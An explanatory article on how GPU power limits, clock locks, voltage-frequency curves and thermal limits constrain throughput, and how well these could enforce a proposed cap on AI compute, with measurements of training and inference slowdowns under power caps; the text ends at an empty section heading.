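# Power, clock and BIOS limits as controls on GPU throughput

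## What decides how fast a GPU computes, and where can a limit be set?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that performs many arithmetic operations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, but the same design suits the matrix multiplications inside neural networks. Most large AI systems now train and run on GPUs or similar chips. Every modern GPU has limits on its power draw, clock speed, voltage and temperature. Manufacturers set these limits to protect the chip and to match it to its power supply and cooling. Owners tighten some of them to save electricity.

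These limits also matter to AI governance, because some proposals would cap the rate at which AI systems may compute. Anthony Aguirre's *How to not build AGI* (Keep the Future Human, 2025) proposes starting with a hard ceiling of 10²⁰ operations per second on the computing behind any AI output, and lists a "speed limit" in the chips as one possible tool. Aguirre argues that the relevant chips already contain the hardware for a first version of the scheme, though he mainly means their cryptographic security features. Power and clock limits are an obvious candidate for enforcing such a cap because they are already in place, but they restrict watts and megahertz rather than operations per second. How closely power and clock speed track operations per second depends on the chip's design and the work it is doing.

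### Units, clocks and the peak rate

Throughput is work done per second. For AI chips, it is usually measured in trillions of floating-point operations per second (TFLOPS), where one operation is an addition or a multiplication of two numbers.

NVIDIA, the largest designer of AI GPUs, divides each chip into near-identical processor blocks, which it calls streaming multiprocessors. A block contains general-purpose arithmetic units and also tensor cores, which do nothing except multiply small matrices and add up the results. A steady electronic pulse, the core clock, sets the pace for all of them. In each clock cycle a block can finish a fixed number of operations, so the peak rate is a simple product:

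peak rate = processor blocks × operations per block per cycle × core clock

*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) calculates this product for NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022. The H100 has 132 blocks, each block performs 4,096 operations per cycle on 16-bit numbers, and the tensor cores run at up to 1.83 GHz (billion cycles per second). Multiplying these figures gives 989.4 TFLOPS (trillion operations per second), matching the published specification of 989. Aguirre's proposed ceiling therefore equals the combined peak rate of about 100,000 H100s.

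The middle term depends on the kind of arithmetic. The general-purpose units in an H100 block perform 256 operations per cycle on 32-bit numbers, a sixteenth of the tensor-core figure. Tensor cores do twice as many operations per cycle on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. NVIDIA's H100 datasheet lists 1,979 TFLOPS for 16-bit work, double the figure above, because it assumes that the chip can skip zeros arranged in a particular pattern. A limit written in operations per second therefore has to specify the kind of arithmetic and whether skipped operations count.

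The manufacturer sets the number of working blocks at the factory. According to NVIDIA's H100 white paper, the full chip design has 144 blocks, of which 132 work in the version for NVIDIA's own SXM5 server board and 114 in the version on a standard PCIe card. The PCIe card also runs at a lower clock speed. Its datasheet rate, excluding the speedup from skipping zeros, implies a tensor-core clock of about 1.62 GHz.

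The core clock is the only term in the formula that still changes after a chip is manufactured, and it changes constantly. Pedersen and colleagues ran a large matrix multiplication on an H100 and sampled the clock a thousand times a second. It ranged from about 1,201 to 1,558 MHz and averaged 1,352 MHz, because the chip's power and thermal management kept adjusting it. At that average, the formula gives about 731 TFLOPS, or 74% of the specification, so the built-in limits already determine how fast an H100 runs under heavy load.

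Different chips can have different throughput at the same clock speed. The GB200, from NVIDIA's next generation, has 148 blocks that each perform 8,192 operations per cycle at 2.062 GHz, for a total of 2,500 TFLOPS. That is two and a half times the H100's rate, and the clock accounts for only about 13% of the difference. A rule that set a maximum clock would therefore have to change with each new design.

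Peak rate is also only an upper limit. Pedersen and colleagues found that useful arithmetic averaged about 25% of peak across 608 training jobs on H100s. Software that wastes less of the chip's time can raise throughput substantially without changing the clock speed.

The GPU's memory has its own clock. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can reach the arithmetic units, equals the memory clock times the data moved per cycle. NVIDIA's A100, the H100's predecessor, has a memory connection 640 bytes wide that transfers data twice per cycle, so at 1.215 GHz its bandwidth is 1.555 terabytes per second. An H100 on the SXM5 board reaches 3.35 terabytes per second.

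### Power and the cube rule

The power that a chip draws has two parts:

power = static power + C × V² × f

Static power comes mostly from current that leaks through transistors even when they are not switching. The rest is dynamic power, which is used to charge and discharge tiny capacitances as circuits change state. The energy this takes grows with the square of the voltage V, so dynamic power is proportional to CV²f, where C is the total capacitance that switches in an average cycle and f is the clock frequency. C depends on the workload, since a chip waiting for data switches fewer circuits than one multiplying matrices continuously. Two programs running at the same clock can therefore draw very different amounts of power.

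Transistors switch faster at a higher voltage, so a chip needs more voltage to run reliably at a higher clock. The GPU's voltage-frequency curve lists the voltage for each clock. Dynamic power is proportional to V²f, so if voltage rises in proportion to the clock, dynamic power grows with the cube of the clock. In that case, lowering the clock by 20% leaves 0.8³, or 51%, of the dynamic power. A power limit therefore lowers the clock by a much smaller percentage than it lowers dynamic power.

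The cube rule is a rough guide only in the upper part of a GPU's clock range, because voltage stops falling below a certain clock. *Going green* (2022), a study of energy tuning, found that the A100's core voltage stayed flat up to 72% of its peak clock and then rose. On the RTX A4000, a workstation card, voltage began to rise at 70%. Below these points, lowering the clock reduces dynamic power only in proportion, so saving each further watt means losing more speed.

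Static power does not fall when the clock is lowered, but it rises with chip temperature. *Optimizing performance per watt on GPUs in High Performance Computing* (2014) reports power at a series of chip temperatures, with the voltage setting unchanged. The fitted curve implies that leakage increases by about 17 W between 30°C and 90°C, on a GPU that drew roughly 150 to 180 W when cool. Better cooling alone therefore leaves more room under a power limit.

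*Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in Modern GPUs* (Afzal, Li and Panzlaff, 2026) fits a different formula to power use in molecular simulations on four NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, from the A40 to the H200. Power rises linearly with clock frequency up to a transition frequency, above which the formula adds a quadratic term. The typical error was under 1%. The transition frequency varied widely between workloads, even on the same GPU, so no single conversion from watts to clock frequency holds for a given chip.

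Lowering the clock can save far less power than the cube rule implies. In *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026) lowered the core clock of an H200 to about a fifth while it generated text. Under the cube rule, dynamic power would fall by a factor of more than 100, but total power fell by a factor of about 1.5 because most of the GPU's power draw did not depend on the core clock.

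### Compute-bound and memory-bound work

A GPU can work only on data that has arrived from memory. The roofline model, a standard tool of performance engineering, expresses this in one line, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) applies to language models:

achievable rate = the lesser of (peak rate) and (memory bandwidth × intensity)

Intensity is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it fetches. When it exceeds the GPU's peak arithmetic rate divided by its memory bandwidth, the arithmetic units are the bottleneck and the work is compute-bound. Below that threshold, the work is memory-bound, and the units sit idle while they wait for data. Ma and colleagues put the threshold at about 206 operations per byte for the H200. The same division gives about 295 for the H100, which has the same peak rate but slower memory.

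Running a trained language model (inference) has two phases, which differ in intensity. In prefill, the GPU processes all the prompt's tokens, the word fragments that models work with, in parallel. It fetches each parameter once and uses it for every token in the prompt, so intensity is high. In decode, the GPU generates the answer one token at a time and must fetch the parameters again for each token. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) describes prefill as often compute-bound, like training, and decode as memory-bound.

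Take a model with 8 billion parameters stored in two bytes each, 16 gigabytes in all, on an H100. Each token requires roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 16 billion operations. At the peak rate the chip could process nearly 62,000 prompt tokens per second in prefill. In decode for a single user it must move 16 gigabytes per token, and at 3.35 terabytes per second it can do so at most 209 times a second. Now halve the core clock and leave the memory clock alone. The prefill ceiling drops to about 31,000 tokens per second, while the decode ceiling stays at 209. (These are upper bounds that leave out the model's attention step, and real systems fall short of them.)

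Operators rarely serve one user at a time. If a GPU generates answers for 32 users in one batch, a single pass over the parameters serves all 32, which raises the arithmetic intensity. Batching cannot share the key-value cache, which holds the stored intermediate results for the text so far, because every conversation has its own. The GPU rereads each cache for every new token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* concludes that this part of decode stays memory-bound at any batch size. The other parts of decode can become compute-bound. Simulations in *SPAD* (2025), a design for specialised inference chips, show decode shifting towards compute-bound at large batches and prefill shifting towards memory-bound when prompts are very short or very long.

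Memory-bound work also depends somewhat on the core clock. In *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026), locking the clock at a low setting cut decode throughput by 31 to 33%. The circuits that request and route data run on the core clock, so when it is low enough they limit memory bandwidth, which the roofline model treats as fixed.

Inference is spending a growing share of its time in the decode phase. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate text before they answer, and *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) finds that such workloads run almost entirely in decode, where memory bandwidth and capacity set the speed. This makes it harder to cap AI systems in use, because the core clock is the easiest quantity to limit but affects decode the least. A limit on the memory clock would act on decode directly, but it is a cruder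 control. Afzal and colleagues left the memory clock unchanged in their tests because its idle setting would have made bandwidth impractically low.

### The layers that hold limits

Limits exist at several layers, from the silicon itself to the server around it. Each layer generally sets the range of settings available to the layers farther from the silicon.

| Layer | What it holds | Who controls it |
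|---|---|---|
| Fuses | Permanent settings, such as which parts of the chip work | Chip maker, once |
| Security processor | The check on which firmware may run | Chip maker |
| VBIOS | Power, clock and voltage tables | Board vendor, with the chip maker's approval |
| Driver | The current power limit and clock lock | Owner, through the chip maker's software |
| Operating system | Permission to change driver settings | Owner |
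| Server management controller | A power limit from outside the operating system | Owner |

Fuses are bits in the chip that the maker can write once and nobody can reset. They are the usual way to turn a design with 144 blocks into a product with 132. Of the three terms in the peak-rate formula, fuses are best suited to limiting the number of blocks. A limit set this way needs no further enforcement, but nobody can adjust it if the rules change later.

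The security processor is a small processor inside the GPU that starts running before the main chip is ready. Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* describes NVIDIA's long-standing design, Falcon, as a family of microcontrollers that handle secure firmware, start-up and power management. Falcon code runs at different levels of trust. Only the most trusted level can access nearly everything on the chip, and the hardware checks the maker's signature on that code before running it. In the H100's generation and the one after it, a dedicated processor that starts from unchangeable memory handles the first step of start-up instead. Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* adds that this processor gives access to stored configuration settings, which can survive a restart and which software can change without a firmware update. Documented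 examples include settings for memory error correction and the links between GPUs.

The VBIOS (video BIOS) is firmware stored in a memory chip on the graphics card. It starts the card when the computer powers up, and it holds the card's clock, voltage and power tables. It consists of several images stored one after another. The Linux kernel documentation page *VBIOS* lists four for one recent NVIDIA chip: a traditional PC start-up image, its modern replacement, and two images of secure firmware. The GPU reads them before any driver loads. The secure firmware then protects a region of the card's memory and places power-management data there, where only the most trusted code can access it.

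Some companies buy chips from NVIDIA or AMD and build their own consumer cards. They ship each card with a VBIOS suited to its cooling and power circuits, so two cards with the same chip can have different power limits. NVIDIA supplies both the chip and the board for data-centre products such as the SXM5, so a regulator has one fewer party to deal with.

Owners normally set limits through the driver, the software that the operating system uses to control the GPU. NVIDIA's command-line tool, nvidia-smi, sets a power limit, and NVIDIA's instructions for it show separate commands for locking and releasing the core and memory clocks. The driver accepts only values within the card's range. In *nvidia-smi -i 0 -pl 80*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, an owner requests a limit of 80 W and the driver rejects it because that card accepts only 100 to 250 W. Afzal and colleagues list the ranges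 for data-centre GPUs, including the H100, which accepts power limits from 350 to 700 W and core clocks from 345 to 1,980 MHz. By the peak-rate formula, the lowest clock leaves about 19% of the rated throughput, so a clock lock can slow compute-bound work much further than the lowest power limit is likely to.

On most systems, the operating system lets only administrators change these settings. This stops ordinary users of a shared machine from changing them, but not the owner, who has administrator rights. For example, the computing centre in Erlangen where Ma and colleagues work sets a 600 W limit on the H200 GPUs in its servers, instead of the default 700 W, and could presumably restore the default with one command per GPU.

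Many servers also contain a management controller, a small separate computer that stays on when the main system is off and lets staff supervise the machine remotely. On suitable servers it can send a power limit to the GPUs without involving the operating system, which is useful to a cloud company that rents out whole machines and does not want tenants to raise the limit. Several power limits can then apply to one GPU at once. The driver takes them all into account and enforces a single effective limit, according to NVIDIA's reference page for the function that reports it, *cuda.bindings.nvml.device_get_enforced_power_limit*.

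## How do power, clock, voltage and thermal limits hold a GPU back?

Power limits, clock locks and thermal limits all slow a GPU by restricting its core clock. A power limit responds to measured power draw and a thermal limit to measured temperature, while a clock lock applies regardless of sensor readings. The voltage-frequency curve sets the highest clock available. When several limits apply at once, the strictest one determines the GPU's clock.

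### The power limit

The power limit depends on a measurement of current. Each supply line on the card runs through a small resistor of known value, and the voltage across it gives the current. For example, 0.1 V across a 0.005 ohm resistor means 20 amps, which is 240 W on a 12 V line. Adding up all the lines gives the power draw of the whole board, including its memory and the losses in its power circuits. Some owners have altered the resistors, which changes the reading.

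Firmware compares the measured power draw with the limit. If the draw is too high, it moves to a lower clock on the voltage-frequency curve, usually with a lower voltage too, and then checks the power again. If the draw is below the limit, it raises the clock until the GPU reaches the power limit or another limit. NVIDIA calls this loop the software power cap in its nvidia-smi manual. The clock keeps changing with the work, as it did in Pedersen and colleagues' H100 test.

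NVIDIA's manual does not give the loop's reaction time. The average power that nvidia-smi reports covers a full second, which is probably much longer than the loop takes to respond. AMD gives more detail about timing in the change log for its management software, which describes two power limits that work together on some GPUs. The lower limit, PPT0, applies to a smoothed reading of input power, and the higher limit, PPT1, applies to the raw reading to catch spikes. In AMD's example, PPT0 is 1,000 W and PPT1 is 1,250 W, so the GPU can briefly draw more than 1,000 W as long as the smoothed reading stays below that level. A limit like PPT0 restricts average power over a period that the manufacturer chooses.

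NVIDIA GPUs have a separate hardware protection against sudden surges, called Fast Trigger. It is one of the causes of a "hardware slowdown", which at least halves the core clock, according to NVIDIA's *NvmlClocksEventReasons*, a reference page on the codes for slowdown causes.

The VBIOS stores the range of power limits that the driver accepts. *Power consumption of GPUs does not go above 100W*, a June 2023 thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, includes readings from a server with four A100s. Each has a default limit of 400 W, which the owner can lower to 100 W but cannot raise. The A100s drew about 50 W each when idle, so a 100 W limit would leave roughly 50 W for computation. On an H100, the owner can lower the limit only to half the default.

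A power limit has no effect on a program that draws less than the limit. An A100 capped at 300 W runs a 250 W program at full speed, and the cap slows the GPU only on programs that would otherwise draw more than 300 W. The same setting can therefore allow very different rates of computation.

When several parties set power limits on one GPU, the lowest applies. AMD's *ROCm 7.1.0 release notes* (2025) describe this rule for the MI300X, a data-centre GPU, when a single virtual machine uses it. Limits can come from the host system, from the virtual machine and from a management link that bypasses both. A tenant who controls the virtual machine can lower the limit but cannot raise it above the one the cloud company has set. NVIDIA also applies the lowest of the limits set on a module that contains both a GPU and a CPU. A regulator would therefore need to control only one of these channels, as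 long as the owner could not change the limit set there.

### The clock lock

To lock a GPU's core clock, the owner gives the driver a minimum and maximum, or a single value, and the GPU uses the nearest clock it supports. The lock does not depend on any sensor. In *GROMACS Unplugged*, a study of molecular simulations, Afzal, Kahler and colleagues (2025) list the clocks that four NVIDIA data-centre GPUs accept. The A100 has 81 settings, from 210 to 1,410 MHz in steps of 15 MHz, and the L40 ranges from 210 to 2,490 MHz. By the peak-rate formula, the lowest setting leaves 15% of the maximum arithmetic rate on the A100 and about 8% on the L40.

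Because the lock uses no measurements, room temperature does not change the ceiling, and false current readings cannot raise it. NVIDIA's manual describes two ways of holding the clock. The default gives the most accurate frequency the hardware supports. The alternative uses feedback controllers, which improve performance per watt in some applications but make the frequency slightly less accurate because they take time to settle.

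Locking the core clock does not change the memory clock, and the choice of memory clocks is very limited. Afzal, Kahler and colleagues list a single value for the A100, 1,215 MHz. The A40, L4 and L40 each have two, a normal speed and an idle speed of 405 MHz, which is between 15 and 22 times slower. An owner therefore could not use a memory clock lock to halve the memory speed of any of these cards. On GPUs of the H100's generation, the ordinary memory lock does not work, and owners have to use a deferred version that takes effect when the driver next initialises the GPU. Decode depends mainly on memory bandwidth, so these restrictions matter for any attempt to cap the speed of a model in use.

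Locking a GPU's core clock reliably caps it but cannot guarantee a minimum speed. According to NVIDIA, the software power cap lowers the clock "below requested clocks", and the thermal limit does the same. If an owner locks an H100 at 1,800 MHz and runs a heavy matrix multiplication, the power limit may well lower the clock to 1,400 MHz. NVIDIA's *Device Commands*, a reference page for programmers, also describes a way to set an upper bound tied to the card's rated power and let the clock drift below it. The A100s in the forum thread were running at 52 MHz, a quarter of the lowest clock an owner can request.

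### The voltage-frequency curve

When another limit requires a new clock, the firmware looks up the matching voltage on the curve and sends that value to the voltage regulator, the circuit that supplies the chip. The regulator then holds the voltage there with a fast feedback loop. The chip has to raise the voltage before the clock when speeding up, and lower the clock before the voltage when slowing down. Otherwise, its circuits would briefly run too fast for their voltage and could produce errors.

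The top of the curve is the highest clock available at the highest voltage the manufacturer allows. An A100 stops at 1,410 MHz even when it is cool and drawing far less than 400 W. Afzal, Kahler and colleagues attribute the different clock ranges of their four GPUs to chip architecture and the BIOS, and say the ends of those ranges reflect the limits of stable operation. NVIDIA's slowdown codes also include a "reliability" limit. The reference page does not define it further, but it probably covers the maximum safe voltage.

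Two chips of the same model can need different voltages at the same clock. The four A100s in the forum thread had the same VBIOS version and all ran at 52 MHz, yet their core voltages ranged from 700 to about 719 millivolts, presumably because NVIDIA calibrates each chip individually. A chip that needs less voltage can run at a higher clock under the same power limit, so identical power limits do not give identical rates even for the same model and program.

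NVIDIA's driver lets administrators shift the voltage-frequency curve by an offset. Many owners overclock or undervolt their cards with a positive offset, which gives a higher clock at each voltage. Rubin, NVIDIA's generation after Blackwell, adds a control called derating that accepts only negative offsets. An offset of −200 MHz would lower a top clock of 2,000 MHz to 1,800 MHz and shift the rest of the curve down by the same amount. NVIDIA presents derating as a way to make performance more predictable. It could also serve as a speed limit, although the administrator who sets the offset can presumably remove it.

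### The thermal limit

Sensors in the chip and its memory measure temperature, and the GPU responds in stages. The A100s in the forum thread have three thresholds for the core:

- At 85°C, software starts to lower the clock.
- At 89°C, the hardware slowdown begins.
- At 92°C, the GPU shuts down.

The memory has its own maximum operating temperature of 95°C. AMD's limits work similarly. In an example from its change log, one GPU slows down when the hottest point on the chip reaches 110°C and shuts down at 115°C.

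Some newer NVIDIA cards report a margin instead of an absolute temperature. The margin shrinks as the chip heats up, and the GPU may start to lower its clock when the margin is zero or below. On some cards, the owner can set a target temperature for the GPU to maintain under load. The A100s in the thread do not have this setting.

The software stage is a feedback loop like the power limit, but a slower one, because the chip and its heat sink take time to warm up and cool down. The clock falls until the chip produces heat no faster than the cooler removes it. At that point, the power the chip can sustain is approximately:

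sustained power = (temperature limit − coolant temperature) / thermal resistance

Thermal resistance is how many degrees the chip warms for each watt it gives off, and a better cooler has a lower value. If the limit is 85°C, the air entering the server is at 35°C and the thermal resistance is 0.125°C per watt, the chip can sustain 400 W. A cooler rated at 0.1°C per watt raises that to 500 W. With the original cooler, lowering the air to 25°C raises it to 480 W.

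A thermal limit is thus a power limit that depends on the cooling. An owner can raise that limit without changing the firmware or driver, by improving the airflow, fitting a liquid cooler or moving the server somewhere colder. With good enough cooling, the GPU never reaches the temperature threshold, and its power limit or the top of its voltage-frequency curve limits it instead. A regulator could require lower temperature thresholds, but throughput would still vary between buildings and seasons.

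### Hardware slowdown and the power brake

The software power and thermal loops adjust the clock gradually, but hardware slowdown is an emergency measure that cuts the core clock by at least half. An A100 running at 1,410 MHz would drop to 705 MHz or less. Excessive temperature, the Fast Trigger protection or the external power brake can trigger the slowdown. The power brake is a signal that the server sends to the GPU, for example when the power supply is overloaded.

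The forum thread describes GPUs slowed by the power brake. A cluster administrator found that the GPUs in one server never drew more than 100 W and that training on them was considerably slower than on other servers. The driver reported an enforced power limit of 400 W and the chips were at 25 to 28°C, so neither power nor temperature readings explained the slowdown. Only the slowdown reasons pointed to the cause, with the hardware slowdown and the power brake active on all four GPUs. A reply explained that the server was signalling the GPUs to throttle and that no software setting available to the user could change this, and advised the administrator to contact the server's vendor.

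The brake held the GPUs back even though the administrator had full control of the software, which makes this case useful for thinking about enforcement. However, the brake is a crude speed limit because it is either on or off, and NVIDIA specifies its effect only as a reduction "by a factor of 2 or more". It also depends on the server's circuitry, which the owner can physically access.

### How the driver reports a slowdown

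NVIDIA's driver keeps a list of possible reasons for a slowdown and marks each one as active or inactive; several can be active at once. For the main reasons, it also counts how many microseconds each has held the clock down. AMD calls the same kind of event a "violation". Its monitoring guide, *GPU violations*, explains that data-centre GPUs from the MI300 series onwards report each violation as a share of the sampling period. A thermal violation of 50% means that heat kept the clock down for half of that time. The figures update at most once every 100 milliseconds, but this limit applies to the reporting, not the control loop.

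| Cause of the slowdown | NVIDIA's reason | Closest AMD violation |
|---|---|---|
| Power draw reaches the limit | Software power cap | Package power tracking |
| Chip gets too hot | Software thermal slowdown | Socket thermal |
| Memory gets too hot | Software thermal slowdown | Memory thermal |
| Chip reaches an emergency temperature | Hardware thermal slowdown | PROCHOT ("processor hot") |
| Voltage regulator gets too hot | No separate reason | Voltage regulator thermal |
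| Server signals the GPU to slow down | Hardware power brake | No separate violation |
| Another GPU in a linked group is slower | Sync boost | No separate violation |

The last row applies when an administrator groups several NVIDIA GPUs so that they run at the same clock. The group then runs at the speed of its slowest member, so one badly cooled card can hold back all the others.

AMD's consumer cards and older data-centre GPUs show only whether a limit is active at that moment. The limits they report include separate ones for electrical current, power and temperature.

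These reports could help an inspector check whether a power limit was slowing a GPU. If the power-cap counter rose by 30 seconds over a minute of work, the limit held the clock down for half of that minute. A clock lock is harder to spot because NVIDIA lists no separate reason code for it, so an inspector would have to compare the current clock with the maximum. NVIDIA has a code for an older command that set "application clocks", but it plans to remove both the command and the code from nvidia-smi. For both power limits and clock locks, the figures come through a driver running on the owner's machine.

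### Who can change the settings and how long they last

AMD's command-line examples use administrator rights to set power caps and clock limits, and NVIDIA requires those rights to set power limits and lock clocks. AMD's tool can set minimum and maximum core and memory clocks on some MI300X models and their successors. AMD suggests lowering the maximum core clock to reduce power violations, although this also lowers peak throughput.

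NVIDIA's power limits and clock locks return to their defaults after a reboot or when the driver reloads. A power limit can disappear even sooner because, according to NVIDIA's *Driver Persistence* (2024), it lasts only while the driver keeps the GPU initialised. On a Linux server without a display, the driver normally initialises a GPU when the first program opens it and shuts it down when the last program exits, so a limit set before one job can be gone before the next. Administrators prevent this with NVIDIA's persistence daemon, a background program that holds the GPU open. On Windows, the driver stays loaded until the computer shuts down.

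The daemon does not preserve the limit through a reboot, so administrators who want a permanent limit have to set it again after each restart, usually with a script. If the script fails, the GPU returns to its default limit, which on the A100s in the forum thread is also the maximum. This is harmless if the limit is meant to save electricity, but a serious weakness if it is meant to enforce a rule.

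NVIDIA's boards contain a small memory called the inforom, which keeps the error-correction mode and certain other settings through a reboot. NVIDIA's examples of these settings do not include the power limit or the clock lock. To make a lower limit last, the manufacturer could reduce the default and maximum in the VBIOS. The driver would then return to the lower value after every restart.

### Newer power management in data centres

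Recent data-centre products manage power across whole modules and servers as well as individual GPUs. From the H100's generation onwards, NVIDIA supports a power limit for a module that combines a GPU with an NVIDIA CPU. The manual also describes a "base power" setting, which is the most a GPU can draw without taking power from another component, such as the CPU. Above that level, the GPU's speed may depend on how busy the CPU is, which makes a power limit an even less precise control on throughput.

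AMD has added a similar feature for servers. Version 7.2.0 of its ROCm software can report the power limit for a whole server, in watts, and whether that limit is active. You cannot tell from the server's limit how fast each of its GPUs can run.

When thousands of GPUs start and stop work together, as they do in training, their combined power draw swings sharply and can disturb the electricity supply. NVIDIA's power smoothing limits how quickly a GPU's power can rise or fall, and sets a minimum. In the manual's example, a module with a 1,000 W ceiling and a 50% floor draws at least 500 W. The smoothing circuitry wears out with use, and the driver reports how much of its life is left. The floor makes it harder for a regulator to infer computation from electricity use, because a GPU may draw hundreds of watts while doing very little.

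NVIDIA also offers workload power profiles, which are ready-made groups of settings for common data-centre uses. Some profiles conflict with one another, so the driver lists the profiles the user requested separately from those it is enforcing. The manual also describes the EDPp multiplier, a power-management setting on data-centre GPUs that system administrators can read through nvidia-smi but cannot change there or through the programming library behind that tool.

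AMD's Peak Tops Limiter comes closer than any of these to the kind of cap that Aguirre proposes. AMD describes it as a control system that prevents the product from ever delivering more than a specified number of trillions of operations per second (TOPS). The limiter does this by adjusting the engine frequency as the GPU works, according to the Linux kernel's change log for *amdgpu_ptl.h* (2026). Like the other limits, it acts on the clock, but its target is a rate of computation instead of a number of watts or degrees.

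The Linux kernel document *Peak Tops Limiter (PTL) sysfs Interface* describes controls that let an administrator turn the limiter on or off for each GPU and choose two preferred number formats from a list of up to five, such as 8-bit integers and 32-bit floating-point numbers. There is no control for the ceiling itself, which probably comes from the firmware, since the driver and firmware exchange information when the limiter starts.

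In its current form, the limiter would not stop an owner who wanted to exceed the cap. The Linux driver leaves it off by default, and an administrator can disable it at any time, as can performance-measurement tools. If both have disabled it, it stays off until both withdraw their requests. For power caps on the MI300X, by contrast, the strictest request applies. To use the limiter for enforcement, AMD would have to prevent the owner from disabling it, but would not need a new way to control throughput.

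### The four limits as rate controls

The clock lock gives the most predictable ceiling of the four, but only for work that depends on the core clock.

| Limit | What the GPU measures | What changes | Speed of response | Does it fix a rate? | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power limit | Current and voltage on the board's supply lines | Core clock and voltage | Fast, but NVIDIA's manual gives no figure | No. The rate depends on the program and the individual chip. | Administrator, within the VBIOS range |
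| Clock lock | Nothing | Core clock | No feedback loop in the default mode | It fixes the peak arithmetic rate, but not memory speed. | Administrator, within the card's range |
| Voltage-frequency curve | Nothing | Voltage at each clock, and the highest clock | Applies at every clock change | It fixes only the top of the range. | Manufacturer; administrators can shift it on many cards |
| Thermal limit | Chip and memory temperature | Core clock, and in an emergency a cut of half or more | Gradual at first, then abrupt | No. Better cooling raises the rate. | Manufacturer; administrators can adjust it on some cards |

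## How much do these limits slow AI workloads?

The same power limit can leave one AI workload at full speed and cut another's speed by three-quarters. Clock locks affect workloads just as unevenly. Training and prefill slow under either kind of limit because they depend on the arithmetic units. Decode often keeps full speed under settings that slow training severely, but it can slow abruptly once a limit is tight enough.

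### What the cube rule predicts

Take a board that draws 700 W at full clock, of which 100 W is static power. The owner sets a 350 W limit. The static power remains, so dynamic power has to fall from 600 W to 250 W. Under the cube rule, the clock falls to the cube root of that ratio:

remaining clock = ((350 − 100) / (700 − 100))^(1/3) = 0.417^(1/3) = 0.75

Halving the board's power therefore slows compute-bound work by about 25%. *GreenLLM* (2025), which describes a system that adjusts GPU clocks while serving language models, uses the same approximation.

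The same formula overestimates the speed at a 200 W limit, giving 55%, because the cube rule stops working at the voltage floor, which *Going green* put at 72% of the A100's peak clock. If the imaginary board has its floor at the same percentage, its dynamic power there is 0.72³ × 600, or 224 W. Below the floor, dynamic power falls only in proportion to the clock. A 200 W limit leaves 100 W of dynamic power, so the clock drops to 0.72 × 100/224, or 32% of its peak. The result for 350 W doesn't change, because the board is still above the floor.

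### Training under a power limit

*AI Application Benchmarking* (2026), from the computing centre in Erlangen, reports measurements that can be compared with these predictions. The tests ran Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on H100s and H200s under power limits from 200 to 700 W. The training test continued the model's pre-training on English text, and the inference test served the model with the largest batch that ran stably. The table shows the share of 700 W throughput retained at two of the limits.

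| Power limit | Cube rule | Cube rule with voltage floor | H100 training | H200 training | H100 inference | H200 inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 W | 79% | 79% | 82% | 65% | 84% | 75% |
| 200 W | 55% | 32% | 32% | 26% | 36% | 24% |

The version with a voltage floor comes close to the H100 results. Some of that is luck, since the 100 W of static power is an invented figure and the floor comes from a different GPU. (These H100s accepted limits down to 200 W, while the ones that Afzal, Li and Panzlaff list stop at 350 W, so the range probably differs between versions of the card.)

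The H200 loses more speed than the H100 at the same power limit. The two have the same arithmetic units but different memory. The H100s in Erlangen are a version with a memory bandwidth of 2.4 terabytes per second, half the H200's 4.8. Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026) found in *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* that memory draws up to about 120 W on the H100 and 220 W on the H200. A power limit covers the whole board, so faster memory leaves less power for arithmetic. If the part of the imaginary board's power that does not depend on the core clock were 250 W instead of 100 W, the prediction for a 400 W limit would drop from 79% to 64%, close to the H200's result in training.

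The power limit can change which GPU is faster. At 700 W, the H200 trained on 34,107 tokens per second and the H100 on 30,271. At 200 W, the H100 was faster, with 9,699 tokens per second to the H200's 8,915.

Image models show a similar gap. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, the H100 kept 96% of its 700 W throughput under a 400 W limit, while the H200 kept 75%. Slow memory was probably already limiting the H100's throughput, so extra power would have added little.

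AMD's MI300X followed power limits less reliably than the NVIDIA cards, drawing more power than the setting allowed when the limit was below 400 W. At 400 W, it kept 78% of the training throughput it reached at its 750 W maximum. Its memory clock also changed with the power limit, unlike those of the NVIDIA cards.

For a wider range of training jobs, Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training*, made 131 runs on groups of 8 to 32 H200s. They trained four open models, with limits between 200 and 700 W. For each job they calculated a ratio at every limit and took the average:

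ratio = percentage fall in power / percentage fall in throughput

A job with a ratio of 1 loses the same percentage of speed as power, and a job with a higher ratio loses less speed. The 25 jobs had ratios between 1.10 and 2.67. Dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, had a median of 1.27. At that ratio, cutting power by 30% reduces throughput by about 24%. The simple cube rule gives an average ratio of about 2.0 for the imaginary 700 W board over the same limits, so real dense models lose much more speed than the rule predicts.

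Mixture-of-experts models use only a small part of their parameters for each token. When Colangelo and colleagues fine-tuned such models by training a small set of added parameters, the median ratio of power cut to throughput loss was 2.10, so a 30% power cut reduces throughput by only about 14%. Pre-training the same kind of model was in between, at 1.43. Colangelo and colleagues attribute the pattern to the H200 lowering its core clock to meet a limit while leaving its memory clock almost unchanged, so jobs that depend more on memory lose less throughput.

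The ratio for a single model can change with sequence length. Fine-tuning gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, gave a ratio of 1.79 on sequences of 2,048 tokens and 2.67 on sequences of 4,096, with the same number of GPUs, batch size and set of power limits. Repeated runs typically agreed to within about 0.5%, so measurement noise cannot explain the difference.

Colangelo and colleagues also tried to predict the ratio from activity counters the GPU already reports. Their best predictor, based on memory activity, explained about half of the variation between jobs, but only about a quarter when they tested it on kinds of job left out of the fit. They found no correlation among dense models alone. An inspector who knew a GPU's power limit and could read its counters would still have only a rough idea of how much the limit was slowing the job.

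### Variation between cards

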